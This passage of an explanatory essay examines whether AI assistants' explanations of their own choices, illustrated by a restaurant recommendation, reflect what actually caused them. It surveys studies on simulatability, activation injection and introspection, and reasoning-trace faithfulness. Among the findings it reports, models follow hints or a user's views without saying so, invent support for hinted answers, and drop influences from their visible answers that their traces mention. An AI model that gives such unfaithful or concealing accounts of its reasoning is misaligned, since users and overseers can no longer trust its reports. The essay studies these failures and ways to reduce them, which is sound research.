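Explanations can improve observers' predictions on average even if some of them mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. Most of the leading commercial models were between 6 and 9 per cent.

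In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a traffic dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. It had let the four men die both times, though its stated principle did not mention sex. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

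The label is a little too strong for some of the other cases. The count includes every case in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some of those explanations were useless but didn't mislead anyone.

In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is compatible with the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, which found that models often failed to mention race and sex. An effect of 3 or 4 percentage points changes few decisions, so it would add few cases to a count of those where all five observers guessed wrong. A simulatability test could also miss the effect of a restaurant's place in the list, if that effect is small and the observers can guess most choices from the ratings and prices.

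### The objection that these tests don't suit language models

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that the usual faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. The tests compare a model's answers before and after a change to its input, on the assumption that different answers reveal different reasons. But a language model may answer differently when its input is unchanged or has only lost a comma. It may also give the same answer after a deletion because it learned that answer in training, or refuse to answer because the edited text looks strange. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude simulatability from their argument, saying in a footnote that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The simulatability results are still a useful check on the objection, because they depend on the same kind of comparison between answers.

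Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the shortfall from a perfect score random variation could explain. They had two models answer the altered questions many times, then calculated how well an ideal observer would do by always predicting each model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this observer would have a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the real explanations. The explanations fell 64.4 points short of a perfect score, and random variation accounted for 22.2 of those points, or about a third. For Gemma 3 27B, it accounted for about a seventh. Variation is a real problem for these tests, but most of the shortfall has some other cause.

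The highest achievable faithfulness score would probably be lower for restaurant recommendations, at least with web search switched on. In the Bali audit, identical requests often produced quite different lists of venues. A researcher could remove some of that variation by saving the search results and giving the assistant the same pages every time. A faithful explanation should arguably report the variation that remains. If the assistant would choose Saffron Yard in four answers out of ten, it should say that the decision was close. Mayne and colleagues write that they never saw a model report this kind of uncertainty.

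Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for Qwen3-32B in three ways, its gain stayed between 26 and 30 per cent. The average was stable, but individual answers could still have changed. Karvonen and colleagues found that small edits to a prompt could change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason, and they filtered such cases out of their main results. This makes the test cleaner but limits the results to behaviour that has an understandable cause. A restaurant test could instead include dummy edits, such as moving a comma. If these change the recommendation as often as deleting the newspaper notice does, there is no evidence that the notice mattered.

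The point about deletions partly weakens the objection. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, this can count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. For restaurants, the result is still ambiguous, because old newspaper articles in the training data may lead the assistant to recommend Lotus Table even after a researcher deletes tonight's notice. Strange-looking text is easier to avoid. Mayne and colleagues used pairs of existing records for most of their questions, so those questions contained no gaps or awkward insertions.

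Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve these problems. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read another model's internal activity, and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change that model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the edited detail and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked one tool's output for an explicit statement that the detail caused the behaviour, they found one for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

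A more lasting limitation, described in the footnote about simulatability, is that observers can learn a lot from an explanation that merely sounds reasonable, as long as the model usually behaves reasonably. This would explain how well other models' explanations did. A high gain therefore shows that explanations are informative, but not that each one reports what caused the choice.

The simulatability score also works best when there are only a few possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues say that extending it to free text is an open problem. A restaurant study could avoid this problem by always offering the same two restaurants. Observers would read the assistant's explanation for choosing Lotus Table, see a version in which Saffron Yard has the newspaper notice instead, and predict which restaurant the assistant would choose. The researchers could then compare the assistant's explanation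 with one from another chatbot that had also picked Lotus Table.

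## Can a model observe how it chose, or does it infer a likely reason?

Suppose the visitor asks, "Why did you choose Lotus Table?" and the assistant replies that the reviews mattered most. There are two accounts of how it produces this reply. According to the imitation account, the model has learned from a lot of text how people justify their choice of restaurant, and it writes a justification that suits Lotus Table. According to the introspection account, it uses information about the processing that led it to name Lotus Table.

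Introspection and imitation of people's explanations could produce the same sentence, and it could be true either way. People often cite reviews, and guest ratings had the largest effect in the hotel experiment, so a model that only imitated people would often be right about itself. But if it chose Lotus Table because it was first in the list, a model imitating people would still credit the reviews, whereas one that could introspect might report the effect of the list. Models' own explanations had a small advantage over those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as a sign of self-knowledge.

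*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has written and can reread. The model must also register the fact about its own state before stating it. A chatbot that calls itself a language model meets only the accuracy condition, because its developers trained it to say so.

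### What the model can draw on when it answers

For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The software usually stores the information from them that later steps need, and a mechanism called attention lets the model use it when computing the next token. When a user asks "why?" in the same conversation, the model can therefore use more than the words "Lotus Table". The stored numbers may also contain some information about the other candidates and how strongly the model favoured each one.

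Whether the activations from the recommendation are still available when the model explains it depends on the product. If the software has discarded them, it can compute them again, and the same model reading the same text will get practically the same numbers. But some products may drop the fetched pages from the conversation before the next message. The model then reads the name "Lotus Table" without the search results, so the recomputed activations contain no trace of the order in which the restaurants appeared. The recomputed activations will also differ from the originals if the product switches to a different model between the two messages.

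Software outside the network makes the random draw between likely tokens, so the draw is never in the model's activations. When two restaurants are almost equally likely, even perfect introspection could reveal only that the choice was close.

In a new conversation, the model has no access to the activations from the old one. If the visitor pastes in yesterday's recommendation and asks about it, the model can draw on those words and on tendencies it learned in training. It might still answer correctly, because a model that tends to favour high ratings may also have learned to say that it does. Similarly, a diner can know that she usually picks spicy food without remembering why she picked a particular restaurant in March.

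### A sum done one way and explained another

The best-known evidence for imitation concerns arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes some of the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

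Anthropic suggests that this happened because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own method of adding without such guidance. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the calculation. The same split could occur when a model recommends a restaurant, since it can learn from people's reviews and guides how to justify a choice, but not how its own network should weigh one restaurant against another.

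A single sum on an older model can't show how often this happens. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The question "how did you get that?" is ambiguous in the same way as the request for a "reason" in the hotel experiment, because a teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants a valid method. Quick arithmetic may also be especially hard to report. An adult who knows by heart that 6 and 9 make 15 can't describe how she retrieved the answer either.

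### People also misreport their reasons

People can sincerely give the wrong reasons for a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. The models in the hotel experiment also didn't mention list position, but nobody asked them about it directly.

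In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), a study of "choice blindness", Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket customers to taste two jams or smell two teas and pick their favourite. The researchers secretly switched the samples, then asked the customers to try their favourite again and explain why they had picked it. The customers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring the product they had turned down.

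A confident, detailed reason is therefore weak evidence that the speaker observed the cause, even when the speaker is a person. The comparison also gives the imitation account some support, since models learn to explain choices from text by people who make these mistakes. But it doesn't show that a model's errors have the same origin as a shopper's, because similar errors can have different causes.

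It also doesn't show that people are always wrong about themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) cite research by Morris and colleagues in which the weights people said they gave to different qualities correlated at about 0.80 with the weights inferred from their choices. That is the highest figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, and other studies found less accurate reports.

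### Training a model to have preferences nobody could guess

Plunkett and colleagues ran a similar test on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In such a test, a model can describe its preferences correctly by guessing. Most people like spacious flats, so a model trained on their writing will probably choose spacious flats too, and it can report that preference without any information about its own processing. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained random preferences into the models.

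The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five qualities, such as floor area and ceiling height, and software gave each quality a random weight between −100 and +100. A negative weight on ceiling height meant Macbeth preferred low ceilings. For each pair of condos, the software picked the one with the higher weighted total.

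The researchers trained the models on 50 of each shopper's choices, 5,000 in all. The training data included the options and choices but not the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each shopper and used these to estimate its revealed weights. The revealed weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly acquired the intended preferences.

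In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models new pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighing each quality, on the same scale from −100 to +100. The models had to give the five numbers without stating a choice, so they had no decision of their own to reread. For each shopper, the researchers averaged the answers to ten such requests and compared the averages with the revealed weights.

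| Whose reports, and about which preferences | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, about the random preferences it had never learned | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices, about its random preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Before training in reporting, about preferences it already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After training in reporting, about preferences it already had | 0.71 | 0.70 |

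These figures are all correlations between reported and revealed weights. The first row checks whether a model could guess the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want a cramped condo as a spacious one, so common sense was no help, and the original models' reports were almost uncorrelated with the weights. The training also didn't fully replace the models' old preferences, and common sense might have revealed what remained of them. But if that had explained the result, the original models would have done much better.

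The correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 are well above zero but far from perfect. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in its revealed weights. A model with this accuracy would often be badly wrong about how much weight it gave a single quality.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models 50 examples of correct reports, one for each of 50 shoppers, and tested the models on the other 50 shoppers. They swapped the two groups and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models couldn't have learned the answers for the other shoppers from these examples, because the weights for one shopper gave no information about the weights for another.

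The third experiment tested preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. They had the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, without giving them any examples. Training in reporting again made the models' descriptions more accurate, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

### What these experiments leave open

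Because the weights were random, the models' information about their trained preferences could not have come from common sense, but this doesn't show how the models obtained it. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, and say that training on the choices may also have created a tendency to describe them correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. The models were also role-playing, so a model that saw Macbeth choose 50 condos may have learned facts about a character called Macbeth and used them both to choose for him and to describe him.

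The third experiment is the closest to an ordinary restaurant recommendation, because a chatbot recommends restaurants with the preferences it already has. It is also the only one without the protection against guessing. If a model assumes that Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal, the same assumption can guide both its choice and its report. The training may have taught the models to turn common sense into better numbers on the scale. Asking an untrained model or a different model to guess the same weights would have helped to distinguish such guessing from self-observation.

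The researchers also told the models which five qualities to rate, so the experiment tests whether a model can report a factor when someone names it, not whether it will mention the factor unprompted. The weights are averages, so, as in the hotel experiment, accurate reports of them don't show that a model would be right about a particular choice.

Other evidence about self-knowledge is mixed. Lindsey describes work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they made a model risk-seeking by adding a learned pattern to its activations. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such self-descriptions partly depend on internal states. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict the same answers.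 But a model can predict its own answer by working it out and then reporting some feature of it, which needn't reveal why it would give that answer.

Song, Hu and Mahowald compared models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. It describes the overall evidence for privileged access (access that an outside observer doesn't have) as mixed.

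### Adding a concept to the model's activations

Plunkett and colleagues tested how well a model can report its general dispositions. To test whether a model can also report its current activations, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, changed them directly. He recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern associated with bread, which he could add to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation.

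In one experiment, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it detected one. At the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected concept and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

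In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean was calm. The concept changed what the model wrote, but the model didn't report it, as with list position in the hotel experiment. The model also detected concepts less often without an explanation of what to look for, which a visitor who asks "why Lotus Table?" doesn't give. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

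Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he had added the pattern for "bread" to its activations while it processed the sentence, it was more likely to answer that the word was intentional. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the "bread" pattern only after the reply, didn't have this effect.

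The visible conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the model can't have relied on the text alone to judge whether it had intended the word "bread". It must have used activations from before the reply, which is good evidence that it can access its internal state within a conversation. Yet the model also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, when the real cause was the injection.

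An assistant asked later why it recommended a restaurant could combine the two in the same way. If someone altered the conversation so that it seemed to have recommended a plumber, it would probably disown the answer. But if someone changed "Lotus Table" to "Saffron Yard", which the model had nearly chosen, the stored activations might give little sign of the switch, and the assistant could well defend Saffron Yard. The customers in Hall and colleagues' study missed at least half of the switches, even between very different flavours. The models may therefore have done better than people on this narrow task, though a random word is easier to spot than a similar jam.

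Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that injection puts them in a situation they never encounter in training or ordinary use. Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models he tested, did best, but among the other models, general ability was not strongly linked to detecting injections. Anthropic has since released several generations of more capable models, so the 20 per cent figure may not apply to its current ones.

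### Information that a model uses but may not be able to report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests why a model might be able to report some influences on its answer and not others. It describes a method for finding, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. The researchers call these patterns collectively the J-space. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

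In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then divided the model's internal representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of a representation's variance. Swapping it for the equivalent part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5 per cent.

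A model can use information without having it in the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the information that guided its writing was separate from what guided its report.

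The question also affects what enters the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model correctly produced an adjective, but the label "adjective" was not among the leading J-space patterns as it read the passage. The label did appear when they asked what part of speech came next. In both cases, the question came before the passage. A visitor asks "why?" only after the model has processed the restaurants for a different purpose and made its choice, so the factors that guided the choice may never have been in a form it could report.

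List position might be such a factor. When the most active J-space patterns were removed, the model still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several reasoning steps fell almost to zero. Picking one restaurant from a list of five is a kind of multiple-choice question, so it might depend mostly on processing outside the J-space. This is speculation, because the reported experiments dealt with languages, sports and similar concepts, not how list order affects a recommendation. The method also mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might miss "it was first in the list".

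The July 2026 research ran a modified version of the injection experiment on the newer Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought. When they injected nothing, the model was most likely to name an elephant. When they injected a J-space pattern while the model read the question, it named the injected concept in most trials. This shows that activations can determine what a model reports. It is less useful as a test of whether the model can detect an injection, since a model that has already claimed to detect a thought has to name one.

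### Is a correct report the same as self-observation?

Singh and colleagues argue that experiments like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, the model must use information that is not available from the input, and it must represent something about its own processing, such as "I guessed that answer". The second requirement is hard to test, because a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. It would be right every time without observing itself in any interesting sense.

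In one of their own experiments, Singh and colleagues re-examined a test by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and then predicted the labels of others, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the initial representations of the words, before the model had processed them. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

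Singh and colleagues' other experiment tested whether models recognise an injection or only detect that their state is unusual. Lindsey's trials couldn't separate these, because the model's state was unusual only when he had injected something. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. Singh and colleagues also discuss Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models can detect that something is abnormal but can't identify the injected concept.

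Lindsey himself suggested that his results might come from a mechanism for detecting anomalies, and he acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate that the models represent their own states. But his Opus models sometimes named the right concept, which they couldn't do just by detecting an anomaly. The sceptics couldn't repeat the experiment on those models because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter their activations, and results from four open models may not apply to them. *Me, Myself, and π*, published in March 2026, reaches a more favourable conclusion than Singh and colleagues. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own ways of responding and acquired it without specific training, although the ability doesn't carry over easily from one model or task to another.

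An explanation is useful to the visitor if it reliably matches the reason for the recommendation, even if the model doesn't observe itself in the strong sense that Singh and colleagues have in mind. It is unclear whether restaurant explanations meet this standard, because these experiments tested reports of injected concepts, trained preferences and chosen words, and none of them asked a model which search result had determined its choice.

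Follow-up questions can create the same problem as the suggestive prompts in the trials. If the visitor asks, "Did you choose Lotus Table because it was first in the list?", the question itself gives the model an explanation. A "yes" could then reflect the model's earlier activations or only the visitor's suggestion.

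## What makes an assistant's explanations more faithful?

Developers may be able to make a model's explanations reflect more accurately what produced its choice, even if the model can't observe how it chose. They can have the model reason in writing before it recommends anything, train it to name the factors that change its answers, or let ordinary software rank the restaurants and have the explanation written from a record of the ranking. Researchers have tested the first two methods mainly on quiz questions, matters of opinion and short texts. Research on the third concerns recommendations, though mostly of films and products.

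### Reasoning before the choice

A reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the recommendation, but it may still omit other factors that did. If Lotus Table came first in the search results, the model may discuss it first and list more of its merits, and the trace will include those merits but not the search order. The search results also stay in the input, so their order can affect the final choice directly. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even a trace the model needs to solve a task may not contain everything the model uses.

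Asking an assistant to give reasons before it chooses therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation. In the hotel experiment, this barely changed the features' effects. The shopping agents gave reasons before choosing but still favoured certain positions, even when told to ignore position.

Researchers usually measure such omissions by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one answer, usually a wrong one. When the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether its reasoning cites the hint as a reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early version of this test from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models followed hints, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning.

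Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on the first models trained to reason at length. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base. When a reasoning trace left the hint out, it could contain false support for the answer. In one example, the question asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The correct answer was the Mississippian, but the professor favoured the Hohokam, and the model wrote that the Hohokam were known for their mounds.

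The improvement did not extend to every kind of hint. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, it almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason. Similarly, a diner who questions a recommendation could get a new restaurant and a list of its merits, with no mention that their doubt prompted the change.

Young reports that later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had an effect, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In March 2026, Young tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint. On average, they mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of such cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

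These figures don't show that traces became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was in all three studies and scored 59, 39 and 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that his higher figure may come from blunter hints, a broader definition of a mention and possible updates to the model. The judging method also made a large difference within his own data. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to other models, raised the overall average to 82.6 per cent and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent.

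The hint most like a restaurant's place in a list moved the wrong answer to the top. It produced only 186 switches in almost 6,000 trials. Young left it out of his comparison of hint types, partly because it inserted no text for his phrase search to find.

Visible answers mentioned the hints much less often than traces did. A simple keyword count found a mention in about 87.5 per cent of Young's traces and 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared each trace with its answer in 10,506 cases. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4 per cent of them, and only the answer did in 0.5 per cent. This evidence doesn't establish Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress what they have recognised, because answers to quiz questions are often short and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. Still, a diner who sees only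 the final answer will usually have less information than one who can read the trace.

### Preferences that arrive through a tool

The newest of these tests is closer to how an assistant with memory and search is used. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and other 2026 releases, on questions that people disagree about, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. Each question came with evidence of the user's view, either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a fetched email. In some cases the evidence stated the view, and in others the model had to infer it from raw messages or browsing history.

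The researchers then took the answers that agreed with the user and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to suit the user's view. All 15 models recorded it 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the evidence came through a tool. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the view. Difficulty understanding the evidence can't explain much of this, because the 11 models tested on their understanding identified the user's side more than 80 per cent of the time.

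Some answers may agree with the user by coincidence, and a trace can't truthfully report a decision the model never made. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence. Coincidence could still account for part of the gap, since answers agreed with the user somewhat less often when the evidence came through a tool.

In a restaurant search, one visitor might write "somewhere cheap, please", while the assistant might infer another visitor's preference by fetching her past bookings, which are all at cheap places. If the results carry over to this case, the trace is less likely to include the second visitor's preference as a reason. She needs that information more, because she may not know that the assistant looked at her bookings.

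Gema and colleagues also tried instructing the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. They compared how often a model followed the user's view without recording that decision when the view came through a tool and when it was in the user's message. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models left the decision out more often when the view was in the message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

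OpenAI's two gpt-oss models left fewer decisions unrecorded at higher reasoning effort settings, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not clearly improve.

A trace may add little even for a careful reader. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna judge how far each answer was tailored to the user. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rank them correctly 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Access to the trace accounted for only one or two percentage points of this when the evidence was in the user's message, and it brought no detectable gain when the evidence came through a tool.

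### Why training for faithfulness is difficult

Developers can train a model to answer quiz questions by giving it the correct answers, but they have no answer key for a model's explanations of its own choices. If two models both recommend Lotus Table, "I chose it for its rating" may be true of only one of them.

Ordinary training may reward unfaithful explanations. Many developers train models on scores from a second model that predicts which responses people will like. Chua and Evans could not access those scoring models, so they used GPT-4o instead. It gave higher scores to responses that concealed the professor's influence than to ones that described it. A scoring model given only the finished response can't detect that the professor's opinion changed the answer. Reasoning that reaches one answer and then switches to the professor's also looks worse than a confident argument.

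### Learning from words that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built their own answer key from the model's behaviour. They used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. Their version blanks out one word at a time:

Influence of a word = probability of the answer with the full text − probability of the same answer with the word blanked out

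Suppose a model recommends Lotus Table with a probability of 70 per cent. Blanking out only the restaurant's rating reduces this to 45 per cent, and blanking out only its newspaper notice reduces it to 62 per cent. The rating has more influence (25 points) than the notice (8 points), so the training example would give the rating as the explanation.

Doi and colleagues applied this to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open model. The models judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, how two sentences were logically related, and what a news headline was about. For each text, the researchers found the most influential word and built an explanation that named the word, repeated the text with the word blanked out, or replaced the word so that the model's answer would change. They then trained the models on 50,000 of these explanations at a time, mixed with some of the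 models' original training data to preserve their other skills.

An explanation passed the test if an edit based on it changed the model's answer. When the larger model explained its judgements of tweets by naming one word, the success rate rose from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent. That is still low, but often no single word is decisive, and even among the explanations the researchers had constructed for training, only 30.4 per cent of a sample passed. Across both models, three tasks and three explanation styles, 15 of the 18 scores improved. Training on the correct answers to the tasks mostly brought little or no improvement, so practice at the tasks can't explain the gains.

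Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After learning to name influential words in tweets, the larger model improved by 7.2 points on the sentence pairs and 4.4 points on the headlines. Gains from training in the other two styles did not carry over reliably. But training in one style often improved explanations in another, which suggests that the models had learned more than a format.

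The researchers also checked whether the model had just learned a trick for doing well on the test. It named words such as "hate" and "love" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines. They take this as a sign that it did not rely on one fixed rule. This is weak evidence, because a model could produce both lists by always naming the word most typical of its answer. A restaurant assistant that always gave the rating as its reason could also score well without any information about its own choice.

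### Rewarding the right mentions

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention a factor only when it had changed their answer. They inserted a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and compared the model's answers with and without it. The model then wrote 16 explanations, and each earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. Training made the model more likely to write the explanations that scored above the average of the 16.

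The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer. A model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn the reward only half the time. For restaurants, the equivalent would be to reward an assistant for mentioning list order when moving Lotus Table down the list would have changed the recommendation, and for not mentioning the order otherwise.

Cheah and colleagues used Siegel and colleagues' correlation, in which 0 means no relationship between what influenced the answer and what the explanation mentions. For random words, the scores rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The paper reports higher scores for hints, 0.66 and 0.61, and up to 0.69 on new sets of questions. But it gives identical figures for a different training method, so one set may be a copying error.

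That other method taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55 for random words, but their explanations still failed to mention the insertions. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence when asked without learning to mention it unprompted. The same may be true of models trained to report their preference weights, since they gave numbers for qualities that the researchers had listed.

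The training carried over to new questions better than to new kinds of factors. Llama scored only 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and training on hints did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction. A developer who trains an assistant to disclose the effects of ratings and press coverage therefore cannot assume it will disclose the effect of list order.

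A score can also rise without the explanation becoming more faithful. The software counted any form of the inserted word as a mention, so "my teacher's opinion played no part" would count as disclosure. The explanations also became shorter, perhaps because a short one is less likely to mention something irrelevant. The models did not start copying more of the question, so Cheah and colleagues ruled that out as a cause of the higher scores.

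The researchers labeled which insertions mattered before training began, but training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations. They did not measure how much the answers changed, so part of the gain may come from the models' decisions moving closer to the old labels. A good score on a test is also weaker evidence of faithfulness once a developer has trained the model on that test. Testing with kinds of factors left out of training would be more informative.

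Both studies define a good explanation by the model's outward behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes on the harder task of training models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms. It examines whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can explain it.

### Writing the explanation from a record

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by having ordinary software choose the restaurants. The software can fetch them, score them with a fixed formula and save every step. The language model then only has to put the saved record into words, rather than explain a choice of its own.

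Suppose the system fetches 30 restaurants, discards 24 that aren't Thai and four that are too far away, and compares the remaining two. It scores each of them out of 10 on four fields, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Field | Weight | Lotus Table | Saffron Yard | Lotus Table's weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.4 | 9 | 8 | +0.4 |
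| Press coverage | 0.2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Regional cooking | 0.3 | 8 | 5 | +0.9 |
| Closeness to the centre | 0.1 | 4 | 9 | −0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 7.8 | 7.0 | +0.8 |

A faithful explanation would be "Lotus Table ranked higher mainly because of its regional cooking and partly because of its reviews, although Saffron Yard is closer to the centre." It would not give press coverage as a reason, because both restaurants scored 7 for it.

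With a fixed formula, a counterfactual test takes only arithmetic. If Lotus Table scored 5 for regional cooking, its total would fall to 6.9 and it would lose to Saffron Yard. If Lotus Table's reviews scored 8, it would still win with 7.4. Without any press coverage, it would lose with 6.4. Lotus Table therefore needed the coverage to stay ahead, but the coverage doesn't explain why it beat Saffron Yard. The record also shows that the pizzeria next door was excluded because it isn't Thai.

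The formula can't easily handle a request such as "somewhere my grandmother would like", and somebody has to choose its weights. If a company raised the weight of a field because restaurants had paid it to, the record would show the higher weight but not the payment.

### Evidence that did not produce the ranking

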